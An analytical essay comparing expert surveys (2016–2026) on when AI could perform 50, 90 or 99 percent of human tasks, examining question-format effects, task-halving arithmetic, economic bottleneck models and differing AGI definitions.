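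The effect has appeared in more than one survey. Grace and colleagues saw it in every prediction question of their 2016 survey and in their pilot studies. In a regression on the 2016 answers, the fixed-probability format made the date for HLMI about 29 percent nearer. In 2019, it seems to have made dates about 43 percent nearer. Zhang and colleagues report 57 percent, but they seem to have misread their coefficient of −0.570. It is on a logarithmic scale, and e^(−0.570) is about 0.57, so the dates were 57 percent as far away.

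The format can also affect whether experts seem to have changed their minds. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked some of the 2016 respondents the HLMI question again, giving each person the same format as before. Among the 27 people with fixed-probability questions, the median 50 percent date was 47 years away in 2016 and 40 in 2019, but the answers as a whole didn't differ significantly. Among the 22 with fixed-year questions, the median probability of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22 to 10 percent, and the group became significantly more sceptical. The groups were small and made up of different people, but a survey with only one format would have found only one of these results.

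The gap between two forecasts can look much larger in one question format than in the other. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the fixed-year groups gave a median chance of 10 percent that machines would outdo humans at every task within 20 years, and 0.01 percent that they would do so in every occupation, which is a thousand times lower. In the fixed-probability format, the median 50 percent dates were about 41 and 100 years away, which differ by a factor of less than three.

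Nobody has established why the question format affects the answers. A fixed-probability question implies that the event will eventually become likely, so a person who doubts this has to name a year anyway or write "never". In the fixed-year format, the same person can enter 0 percent. The years listed in a fixed-year question may also suggest a range in which the answer should fall.

Misunderstandings may contribute too. Some fixed-year respondents seem to have divided 100 percent among the dates instead of giving the chance by each date. Someone who thinks the chance is 20 percent in the first ten years, 30 percent in the next ten and 50 percent after that might enter 20, 30 and 50. Treated as the chance by each date, these numbers put the 50 percent date at 40 years, when the person meant 20. Grace and colleagues removed answers that added up to 100 only if the respondent had also given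 falling probabilities elsewhere, so some of these mistakes may remain.

It is also unknown which format produces more accurate forecasts, as Grace and colleagues say in their January 2024 preprint on the 2023 survey. They give both formats equal weight, which puts the 50 percent date for HLMI 24 years away, about 1.4 times as far as the fixed-probability answers alone.

The 2018 survey has no such correction, because it used only the format that produces earlier dates. If the same ratio applied, the 50 percent date for AI doing 90 percent of human tasks would move from 2043 to about 2053, or from 25 years after the survey to about 35. This estimate is rough because the ratio comes from a different question and a later year. Still, the format may explain some of the difference between the 2018 dates and the combined AI Impacts dates.

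### Two dates for half of human tasks

The 2018 questionnaire had one fixed-year question, but it asked for a share of tasks instead of a probability. A straight line between its medians for 2023 and 2028 reaches half of human tasks after about 7.5 years, compared with ten years in the direct answers. The fixed-year question therefore gives the earlier date, whereas the AI Impacts effect would make it later, so that effect can't explain the difference.

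Much of the conflict comes from assuming a straight line. At least half of the respondents expected AI to be able to do 60 percent or more of human tasks by 2028. To be consistent, they should also have expected AI to be able to do half of human tasks within ten years, and at least half of all respondents did expect this. The medians are compatible with AI reaching that level at any date between 2023 and 2028. Respondents who had 2025 or 2026 in mind may also have rounded their answer to ten years.

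The aggregate forecast of 11.6 years is harder to reconcile with the task shares. Curve fitting explains some of the difference, since it moved the forecast from 10 years to 11.6. Dropping the five people who answered "never" doesn't explain the rest, because including them would make the forecast later.

A "best guess" may also mean the most likely figure rather than the one with even odds of being reached. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 45 percent chance that AI will be able to do about 60 percent of tasks in 2028, and a 55 percent chance that progress will stall somewhere between 20 and 49 percent. Their best guess for 2028 is 60 percent. But they see only a 45 percent chance that AI will be able to do at least half of human tasks by then, so the date at which they would give that even odds is after 2028.

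The two pages may also have set different standards. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention the level of a typical human in describing the questions about dates, but not in describing the question about shares. If the first page left out that standard, some respondents may have counted tasks that AI could do only poorly. Everyone answered both questions, so comparing each person's two answers would help separate these explanations, but the preprint reports only group results.

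## How the date moves from 50 to 90 to 99 percent

In the aggregate forecast from 2018, all AI systems together have a 50 percent chance of being able to do half of human tasks after 11.6 years, 90 percent after 24.8 years and 99 percent after 50.4 years. Going from 50 to 90 percent of tasks takes 13.1 years and going from 90 to 99 percent takes another 25.7, so each percentage point takes almost nine times as long in the second step.

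### Halving the tasks that are left

Much of this slowdown comes from the percentage scale. Out of 1,000 tasks, AI that can do 50 percent leaves 500, AI that can do 90 percent leaves 100, and AI that can do 99 percent leaves 10. The step from 50 to 90 percent cuts the remaining tasks to a fifth, while the step from 90 to 99 percent cuts them to a tenth, which is a bigger proportional change even though it involves fewer tasks.

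Counting how many times the number of tasks left falls by half makes the steps comparable:

number of halvings = log₂(tasks left at the start ÷ tasks left at the end)

| Step | Tasks left | Halvings | Years | Years per halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 50% of tasks | 78.5% to 50% | 0.65 | 11.6 | 17.9 |
| 50% to 90% of tasks | 50% to 10% | 2.32 | 13.1 | 5.7 |
| 90% to 99% of tasks | 10% to 1% | 3.32 | 25.7 | 7.7 |

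After 90 percent, halving the share of tasks that AI can't yet do takes 7.7 years instead of 5.7. The step from 90 to 99 percent takes 25.7 years, but would have taken 18.8 at the earlier pace because of the number of halvings needed. The other 6.9 years reflect a belief that the last tasks are harder or that progress will slow.

The top row is rougher because it starts from respondents' guesses about 2018, which were widely scattered and had a median of 21.5 percent. Taken at face value, the row means respondents expected progress to be slowest at the beginning.

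The raw medians of 10, 25 and 50 years give weaker evidence for a slowdown after 90 percent. They imply that the share of tasks AI can't do halves every 6.5 years between 50 and 90 percent, and every 7.5 years after that. With no slowdown, the median for 99 percent of tasks would have been 46.5 years, and someone with 46 or 47 years in mind might well have written 50. However, the "never" answers suggest a larger slowdown than the medians show, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues left them out and there were more of them at 99 percent than at 90.

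In the aggregate forecast, the slowdown is also larger at higher probability levels. The time per halving rises from 2.9 to 3.6 years at 10 percent probability, and from 9.1 to 14.2 years at 90 percent. Respondents seem to have thought that if progress is slower than expected, the shortfall will be greatest at the end, although the fitted curves are least reliable at these probability levels.

### The case that the last tasks are harder

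Variation in task difficulty doesn't by itself make the move from 90 to 99 percent slower than the move from 50 to 90. It is one argument for expecting a slowdown, because AI will manage the easy tasks first and, if it improves steadily, take longer to reach the hard ones. But if difficulty follows a bell curve and AI's ability rises by the same amount every year, going from 50 to 90 percent of tasks means moving 1.28 standard deviations along the curve, and going from 90 to 99 percent means moving another 1.04. If the first move takes 13.1 years, the second takes 10.7, because a bell curve has very few extremely hard tasks.

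The respondents' 25.7 years therefore require either slower progress or a group of tasks much harder than the rest. Past automation offers a partial test of whether progress slows. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), estimates that machines had taken over 33 percent of tasks in American private business by 1950, 55 percent by 1975, 72 percent by 2000 and 81 percent by 2023. The gains shrank from 22 percentage points in the first 25 years to nine in the last 23. Yet the share of tasks left to people fell at a fairly steady rate, one that would halve it in 44 years in the first period, 37 in the second and 41 in the third.

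Those figures show no lasting slowdown beyond what the percentage scale produces, but they stop at 81 percent, below the disputed range. They are also preliminary. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the tasks in each industry and judge how much of each task machines had taken over in each decade, a step they call "heroic".

If the share of tasks left to humans halves every 40 years, going from 90 to 99 percent would take about 130 years. The 2018 respondents expected a pace five to seven times as fast. Some difference is expected, because they were forecasting what AI could feasibly do, while Jones and Tonetti estimate what machines actually do. Still, even the 2018 forecasts that look cautious would require a sharp break with the past.

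Physical tasks are the usual candidates for an especially hard group. Jones and Tonetti cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for people tend to be hard for machines. Evolution shaped human walking, dexterity and vision over millions of years, but it did little to prepare people for chess or advanced mathematics. Their examples of work that people will probably still do for several decades include rewiring a renovated building, helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Sport differs from the others because spectators may want to watch people however well robots play.

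*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a formal condition under which people keep doing physical work. Suppose an essential task takes a billion hours of human work a year, and replacing each hour would take 1,000 units of computing power. Full automation would need a trillion units. If the world can never supply more than half a trillion, people will keep doing part of the work. This condition is about how much of the work machines can take over, but the task would still count as feasible under the 2018 definition if a single robot could do it as well as a typical human.

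If AI could never do a very small share of tasks, that would be enough to produce the respondents' dates. Suppose that share is 0.64 percent, and the number of other tasks left halves every 5.5 years. This reproduces the 13.1 years from 50 to 90 percent and the 25.7 years from 90 to 99 percent. At 99 percent, AI would have only 0.36 percent of tasks still to master, so getting there from 90 percent would take 4.7 halvings, rather than the 3.3 needed if AI could eventually do every task. The survey results don't show whether this or a gradual increase in difficulty explains the dates.

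### How the last gap could close quickly

AI might also become able to do the remaining tasks at about the same time. If plumbing, nursing and kitchen work all depend on robots that can reliably handle unfamiliar objects, one advance could make it feasible to automate all three. *Bayesian Investor's Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones and Tonetti, predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than humans at any of their example tasks that economic growth requires.

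The blogger's main reason is that about a decade ago AI moved from programs for single tasks to systems whose learning carries over between tasks. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect of this change. The blogger also argues that robot software can now learn about as well as people, so robots now need only more data, more computing and fairly ordinary hardware engineering.

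The argument is weakest where it moves from software to physical work. The blogger cites METR's rapidly growing time horizons, which come largely from software tasks, and asserts that the pattern extends to physical ones. The post cites research on robot dexterity but gives no comparable trend for robots. The blogger also accepts that something may prevent the automation of dementia care or sport, but argues that growth doesn't depend on them. The 2018 thresholds count every paid task, whether or not growth depends on it, so AI could still fall short of 99 percent in 2030 even if the blogger is right about growth.

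Another possible route to 99 percent is AI that speeds up AI research. Suppose progress doubles in speed once AI can do 90 percent of tasks. The share of tasks AI can't do would then halve every 2.8 years, and AI would reach 99 percent in 9.4 years, around 2052. If progress became ten times as fast instead, it would take less than two years. The 2018 dates may not account for this possibility, since respondents could answer the questions without considering AI that does AI research.

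In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation yields more ideas, which lead to more automation. But research also consists of many tasks, and the slowest ones limit its pace. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. Even if machines across the whole economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, automating the last essential tasks in the model takes about 40 years from 2020. Income in the model then grows explosively, heading towards infinity just before 2060.

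### The fragile 99 percent threshold

At the pace the respondents expect, AI takes about two months to go from 50 to 51 percent of human tasks, about nine months from 89 to 90 percent, and 7.7 years from 98 to 99 percent. A dispute about 1 percent of the tasks therefore hardly affects a forecast for 50 percent, but it can move a forecast for 99 percent by almost eight years.

For example, suppose AI can do 985 of 1,000 tasks, and six of the other 15 are like professional sport, where customers want a human. If those six stay on the list, AI can do 98.5 percent of the tasks. If the share it can't do halves every 7.7 years, it will reach 99 percent about four and a half years later. If the people scoring the forecast remove the six, AI can do 985 of 994 tasks, or 99.1 percent, and has already reached the threshold.

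A more basic problem arises if the share of tasks that only humans can do is close to 1 percent. If there are nine such tasks in every 1,000, AI reaches 99 percent only after mastering all but one of the other 991, and if there are 11, it never does. Someone who answered "never" in 2018 and someone who answered "50 years" may therefore have disagreed about only a couple of tasks in every 1,000. A forecast for "every" task is even more fragile, because one disputed task can decide it.

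A mistake about how many tasks are permanently human matters much less at 90 percent than at 99. If 1 percent of tasks are permanently human, AI has to do about 91 percent of the rest to reach 90 percent overall. If 3 percent are, it has to do about 93 percent of the rest. A few unusual jobs therefore can't change the result at 90 percent, but it can still change depending on how people count tasks.

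### Ninety percent of tasks or 90 percent probability

In the 2018 survey, the median answer was 50 years both for a 90 percent chance that AI can do 90 percent of tasks and for a 50 percent chance that it can do 99 percent. The aggregate forecasts were 49.4 and 50.4 years, respectively. To understand a summary of the first answer such as "90 percent by 2068", readers need to know that 90 percent is both the task share and the probability. A reader who assumes a 50 percent chance will place the respondents' forecast for 90 percent of tasks 25 years too late.

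Raising either the share of tasks or the probability level makes the forecast date later, so the two are easy to confuse. One way to avoid this is to fix the year and list the chance of each outcome. Subtracting the aggregate curves from one another gives approximate chances for 2068.

| Share of human tasks AI can do in 2068 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Less than 50% | 1% |
| 50% to 90% | 9% |
| 90% to 99% | 40% |
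| 99% or more | 50% |

The table shows that most of the uncertainty about 2068 is over how much of the last tenth of human tasks AI will be able to do. Someone planning for that year would have little reason to prepare for AI that can do less than half of human tasks, but would need to consider both the possibility that people are still needed for several percent of tasks and the possibility that they are needed for almost none.

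### What each threshold means for output

Suppose a project takes a person 100 hours, and AI can do 90 hours of it instantly. The person still needs ten hours for the rest, so the project goes ten times as fast. Making the AI even better at its own part wouldn't help. This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, where it limits how much a program gains from extra processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to people working with AI:

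speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ N)

Here p is the share of the work that AI can do, and N is how many times faster AI does that share. As N grows, the overall speed-up approaches 1 ÷ (1 − p).

| Share of the work AI can do | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

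Halving the share of work that humans still do doubles the limit on the speed-up. Going from 50 to 90 percent raises that limit fivefold, and going from 90 to 99 percent raises it tenfold, so the last nine points can matter more for output than the 40 before them. They matter much less if AI is only moderately fast. If AI works at ten times human speed, going from 90 to 99 percent raises the speed-up from 5.3 to 9.2.

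The law applies to shares of working time, so a forecast for 90 percent of tasks, counted one by one, doesn't imply a limit of ten. If the other 10 percent of tasks take up half of all working hours, the limit is two.

It also assumes that the amount of work in a project is fixed. A rival rule, Gustafson's law, covers people who use the extra capacity to do more in the same time. A lawyer might spend the same ten hours on strategy but have AI read a million documents instead of 1,000. The case would finish no sooner, but the lawyer would know far more about it. *The Novelty Bottleneck* accepts this for routine work, but argues that adding AI agents doesn't speed up work on the new kinds of problem that people still have to think through.

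When a machine takes over one task in a job, the worker has more time for the others and may do them better. Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) studies this effect in jobs where every task matters to the final result. Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a radiologist who no longer sorts routine scans and can spend longer on difficult diagnoses. Output could then improve by more than Amdahl's law allows, because the law assumes that the human part of the work stays the same.

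The order of the tasks matters as well. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats production as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out adjacent steps as an unbroken chain. If AI can do every step in a sequence of ten except the fifth, a person has to check the first four, do the fifth and hand the work back. Once AI can do the fifth too, those handovers disappear, so automating it saves more time than the person spent doing it. Demirer and colleagues find that productivity can therefore rise unevenly as AI improves. A forecast of how many steps AI can do won't show when productivity will jump.

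### When the remaining tasks hold back the economy

Economists call tasks that limit total output "weak links" or bottlenecks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if the output of every task but one were unlimited, total output would equal the output of the remaining task. How tightly a scarce task limits total output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is zero, no substitution is possible. Every task remains essential at any value below 1, and Jones and Tonetti use 0.3.

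If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes, output rises by this factor:

output gain = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which is about 2 percent of the American economy. Infinitely productive software would raise output by about 1 percent if σ is 0.3 and by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5. They then suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy. Output would then rise by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3.

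The next table applies the formula to the 2018 thresholds, treating them as shares of cost.

| Share of costs | Gain with σ = 0.3 | Gain with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times |

With σ at 0.5, the gains happen to equal the limits from Amdahl's law. With σ at 0.3, they are far smaller, partly because the formula keeps the same number of people on the remaining tasks, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that workers spend the time they save on those tasks. If displaced workers could all retrain as electricians and carers, the gains in the table would be larger.

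The result for 99 percent also depends heavily on σ, which is hard to measure for an economy unlike any that has existed. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between the two groups' growth forecasts to how seriously economists take weak links. The blogger Bayesian Investor replies that σ stops mattering for human labour once machines can do all the tasks that growth needs, and expects annual growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. In Jones and Tonetti's fast case, annual growth approaches 10 percent.

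Long-run growth depends on whether the last few tasks are essential. Jones and Tonetti run their model once with all tasks eventually automated and once with 3 percent permanently done by people. If automation continues at its historical pace, the two paths look the same for about 75 years. After that, growth becomes explosive if all tasks are automated, but otherwise falls back to the slow rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks. In the scenario with faster automation, the paths split by about 2060.

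In the version where some tasks always remain human, people end up with nearly all income, because their work is the only scarce thing left. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches the opposite result for a world in which computers can do all economically valuable work. In Restrepo's model, growth requires bottleneck work but not supplementary work. The economy automates all the bottleneck work and may leave some supplementary work to people, whose share of income falls towards zero. So if people still do 1 percent of tasks, they could receive nearly all income or almost none.

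Restrepo's argument also suggests that companies may not automate every task AI can do. Restrepo writes, as quoted in Fortune (2026), that much of today's work "may never be automated", because computing power is more valuable elsewhere. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) finds a similar limit within single tasks. Each further improvement in an AI system's accuracy costs more than the last, so the cheapest arrangement is often for AI to do most of a task and a person to do the rest, permanently. AI might therefore be able to do 99 percent of tasks while companies have fully automated far fewer.

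The date when AI can do 90 or 99 percent of tasks is a poor guide to when it becomes dangerous, because AI could do harm before it can do that many. Jones points out that damaging a single link can break a chain, so someone could use AI that is superhuman only at software engineering to attack the financial system.

### From 90 percent of tasks to 90 percent of jobs

The journal version of the 2018 survey uses the phrase "90% labor displacement", which equates a task AI can do with work a person has lost. Gans and Goldfarb warn that adding up automation risk task by task overstates displacement when tasks depend on one another. They add that workers' income can rise because their remaining tasks become more valuable.

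The effect on a job also depends on which tasks are automated. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, find that when automation removes an occupation's simpler tasks, the remaining work needs more expertise. Wages rise, but less expert workers are displaced. When automation removes the most complex tasks, the remaining work needs less expertise and more people can do it. Wages could therefore move in opposite directions in two occupations that each lose 90 percent of their tasks.

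*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether economists expect such displacement. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with strong track records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast the American economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. It can outperform any freelance software engineer, paralegal or customer service agent, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people, a stricter condition than in the 2018 survey.

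The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average. The table compares their median forecasts for 2050 under slow and rapid progress.

| Forecast for 2050 | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Adults working or looking for work | 59.2% | 55% |
| Unemployment rate | 5% | 6% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 52% | 45% |
| Working hours that involve generative AI | 25% | 62% |

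In the top two rows combined, about 56 percent of adults would have jobs after slow progress and 52 percent after rapid progress, so about 8 percent fewer people would be working. Karger and colleagues put the loss due to AI at around 10 million jobs. If AI displaced 90 percent of workers and none found other work, only about 6 percent of adults would have jobs. The economists thus expect a large social change, but nothing close to 90 percent displacement, even 20 years after AI surpasses people at most tasks.

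One reason is slow adoption. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI already surpasses people by 2030, but the economists expect only 24 percent of working hours to involve generative AI that year. They compare AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to affect productivity, and mention shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Another reason is that people change jobs. In the same scenario, the economists expect care and service work to grow from 46 to 57 percent of the labour force by 2050, while skilled trades and industrial work shrink from 13 to 8 percent.

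Their growth forecast is also far below the limits from Amdahl's law. They expect growth of 3.5 percent a year by 2050 under rapid progress, compared with 2.5 percent in their overall forecast. Karger and colleagues calculate that the faster path would make the economy 25 percent larger in 2050. The AI experts expect a bigger effect, with growth of 5.3 percent and unemployment of 8 percent, but they don't predict mass displacement either.

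These forecasts show what economists believe about the step from tasks to jobs, but they don't prove those beliefs right. The respondents were a small, self-selected group, and Karger and colleagues suspect that the historical charts in the questionnaire kept answers close to past experience. Respondents who didn't take the scenario literally usually assumed slower progress in robotics, which would leave more physical work for people. "Most" tasks may also mean much less than 90 percent.

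The economists' combined forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress give roughly a one in seven chance that fewer than 45 percent of adults will be working or looking for work. The economists disagreed much more about how highly capable AI would affect employment than about whether it would arrive. In their forecasts of the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement about the effects within a given scenario accounts for about 40 percent of the total variance, while disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for 0.2 percent. Economists who agree on when AI will be able to do most human tasks may therefore still expect very different labour markets.

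## How other surveys set the bar

Other surveys have asked when AI will be able to do most or all human work, but their conditions differ from those in the 2018 survey. Some require AI to do every task instead of 90 or 99 percent of them, some leave out physical work, and some limit what the AI may cost. The table compares these conditions. Each date is when the forecast chance of meeting them reaches 50 percent.

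| Survey | Task share | Worker to match or beat | Cost condition | Physical work | One system or many | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 survey | 90% of tasks | Match a typical human | None | Included | All systems together | 2043 |
| 2018 survey | 99% of tasks | Match a typical human | None | Included | All systems together | 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Beat the median person paid for the task | None | Not excluded | All machines together | 2060 |
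| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every task | Beat human workers | Cheaper than humans | Not excluded | Not specified | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every occupation | Beat human workers | Cheaper than humans | Not excluded | Not specified | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Beat a 90th-percentile professional | At most five times the human cost | Excluded | One commercial system | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

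The dates in the table don't consistently get later as the bar rises, even though a higher bar should take longer to reach. The 2023 respondents put machines that do every task better than human workers at 2047, while the 2018 respondents put machines that do 99 percent of tasks at the level of a typical human at 2068. The first bar is higher, because machines that meet it also meet the second, setting aside tasks that need a person by their nature. The surveys also took place in different years, reached different people and turned answers into dates in different ways, and any of these differences can affect the date more than the bar does.

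### Every task or every occupation

The AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 used two thresholds of 100 percent. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers every task. Full automation of labour (FAOL) requires that unaided machines be able to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions are about feasibility, not adoption.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
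|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then became 13 years earlier in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Over the same two periods, the FAOL date became 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. The 2022 survey covered researchers from two conferences, and the 2023 survey added four more venues. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new venues had similar opinions, so the wider sample probably didn't cause the 2023 shifts.

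Forecasts for specific, near-term tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, changed much less than forecasts for the general, distant event. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, forecasts for 21 moved earlier and forecasts for 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year.

The peer-reviewed version of the 2023 results came out in October 2025. AI Impacts does not appear to have published a newer survey since.

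### Why two similar events came out 69 years apart

Full automation of labour (FAOL) should come no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because if an occupation is a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Yet respondents in all three surveys put FAOL at least 69 years later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues call this gap surprising and can't explain it. They assigned the questions at random, so the gap isn't due to more sceptical people being asked about FAOL. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL.

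Only the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) told respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. Someone who expects a war or an economic collapse might therefore give a later date for full automation of labor (FAOL), but the early dates suggest that this explains little of the gap. Respondents gave HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047, and interpolating between these gives roughly 30 percent by 2037. They gave FAOL only 10 percent by 2037. For disruption to explain the whole difference, respondents would have to expect it to prevent FAOL in two thirds of the cases where it would otherwise arrive within those 14 years.

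The order of the questions is a more likely influence. Before answering about FAOL, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable, so they had a hard case in mind when they reached the question about all occupations. No such questions came before the HLMI question, so respondents may have pictured typical tasks instead of the most difficult ones.

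Another forecast from the same survey supports this. In the preprint by Grace and colleagues, the 50 percent date for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was 27 years away, while the HLMI date was 24 years away. "Every task" arguably includes mathematicians' research, in which case machines can't do every task before they can solve such a problem. Different random groups answered the two questions, but the order still suggests that many people answered the HLMI question with something less than every task in mind.

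The preprint offers two more explanations. Respondents may have included physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks, or they may have taken FAOL to require employers to adopt the machines. The occupations that respondents named as among the last to be automated are some evidence against the first explanation, since the largest categories were computing and mathematics (91 answers), the sciences (77) and healthcare practitioners (56). The second is more plausible, since people may think of an occupation as automated only when hardly anyone works in it.

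Whatever the cause, the whole forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) is later than the one for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Counting from 2023, the wait is 3.5 times as long at the 10 percent level and 3.9 times as long at the 50 percent level. Switching between the fixed-probability and fixed-year formats changed the wait for HLMI by a factor of two. Replacing "tasks" with "occupations", together with the questions that came before, had almost twice as large an effect.

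Grace and colleagues calculated a third date from respondents' estimates of how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. Extending that rate, without any acceleration, gave a median of 19 more years. This is close to the HLMI forecast, but each estimate covers only one research area. Someone who expects human-level translation in 19 years may expect robot surgeons much later.

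### More than 90 percent of tasks in 2019

The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues set the bar closest to the 2018 survey's. They asked when machines would collectively be able to do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. They called this human-level machine intelligence. The AI Impacts term has the same initials but sets a higher bar. Zhang and colleagues contacted all 2,652 authors at the 2018 meetings of ICML and NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, and based the aggregate forecast on responses from 289 of them. The forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2060, 17 years later than the 2018 survey's date for 90 percent of tasks.

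The wording can't explain much of that difference. Beating the median worker is slightly harder than matching a typical human, but AI that can do one will probably do the other soon afterwards. Two differences in method are large enough to matter:

- **Who answered.** The 2018 sample included the HLAI attendees, whose median of 15 years for 90 percent of tasks was about half as long as for similar people elsewhere. This implies about 29 years for the others.
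- **The question format.** Unlike the 2018 team, Zhang and colleagues combined fixed-probability and fixed-year answers. Doing so made the 2023 HLMI date about 1.4 times as far away.

Multiplying 29 years by 1.4 gives 41 years, or 2059. The close match to 2060 is partly luck, since both corrections are rough, but it shows that two surveys' forecasts can differ by 17 years without their respondents disagreeing much about AI.

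In 2019, 49 people from the 2016 AI Impacts survey again answered the question about when AI would be able to do every task. The date by which their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of this moved from 2062 to 2076. That is 16 years later than the 2060 date that new respondents gave for 90 percent of tasks, but not all of the gap can be attributed to the higher bar. The 49 had already given a later date in 2016 than the full group, whose date was 2058 by the method Zhang and colleagues used. The higher bar and chance could explain the remaining 12 years, since in such a small group even the move from 2062 to 2076 was not statistically significant.

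Researchers may have become more sceptical between 2016 and 2019. The 2016 date of 2058 was for every task, while the 2019 date of 2060 was for just over 90 percent, so they gave about the same date for an easier achievement. The 49 people who answered twice also seem to have become more sceptical. Zhang and colleagues, however, interpret the similar dates as a sign that expert opinion was stable.

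### One commercial system in every office job

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with strong track records. Its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about AGI. To count as AGI, a single commercially available system has to pass the 90 percent threshold in every mainly non-physical occupation, under the standard and cost limit in the table. The system is compared with how people performed in 2025, so the bar doesn't rise if workers get better at their jobs.

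The LEAP bar is higher than it looks because the 90 percent applies to each occupation separately. If there were 500 office occupations, a system that could do 99 percent of the tasks in 499 of them and 89 percent in the last would not qualify, even though it could do almost 99 percent of the tasks overall. In the 2018 survey, the same system would easily pass the 90 percent threshold for those tasks. The LEAP bar is still lower than FAOL in one respect, because a system could meet it while people continued to do a tenth of the work in every office occupation, leaving none fully automatable.

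The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it does arrive by then, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that it arrives by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying by 80 percent gives overall chances of 20, 40 and 60 percent for those dates.

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
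| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

If the chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50 percent around 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate answers, but it is a better comparison for the HLMI date of 2047, which doesn't assume that HLMI arrives before 2100. The skilled forecasters also gave AGI an 80 percent chance, with a conditional median of 2047.

A footnote to the institute's results gives a different definition, which requires a commercial system to beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person at a task is harder than beating the 90th percentile, and the footnote has no cost limit. According to the main text, the question used the longer definition, so anyone who quotes the footnote with the 2050 date is describing a somewhat different event.

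LEAP has published at least two waves since then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth, on catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth, on possible benefits. Neither appears to have updated the AGI date.

### Forecasting what a panel will agree on

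LEAP panellists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and the year when this would happen. They did not directly forecast when a system would meet the definition. A vote has a clear result, so the institute can score the forecasts even if nobody agrees on a test for AGI.

The disadvantage is that each answer includes a guess about other people. A panellist who expects AGI in 2040 should answer 2045 if they think colleagues will need five years to accept it, or a date before 2040 if they think impressive demonstrations will persuade colleagues too early. LEAP is a three-year project, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The median date of 2050 is more than 20 years after the project is due to end, so panellists have to imagine a vote that may never take place.

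Forecasts about a panel are easy to misinterpret, as an earlier LEAP question shows. In 2025 the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each one as the best match at the end of 2030. The average expert answered 23 percent for rapid progress. The institute reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, although the question asked about the share of panellists who would choose that scenario.

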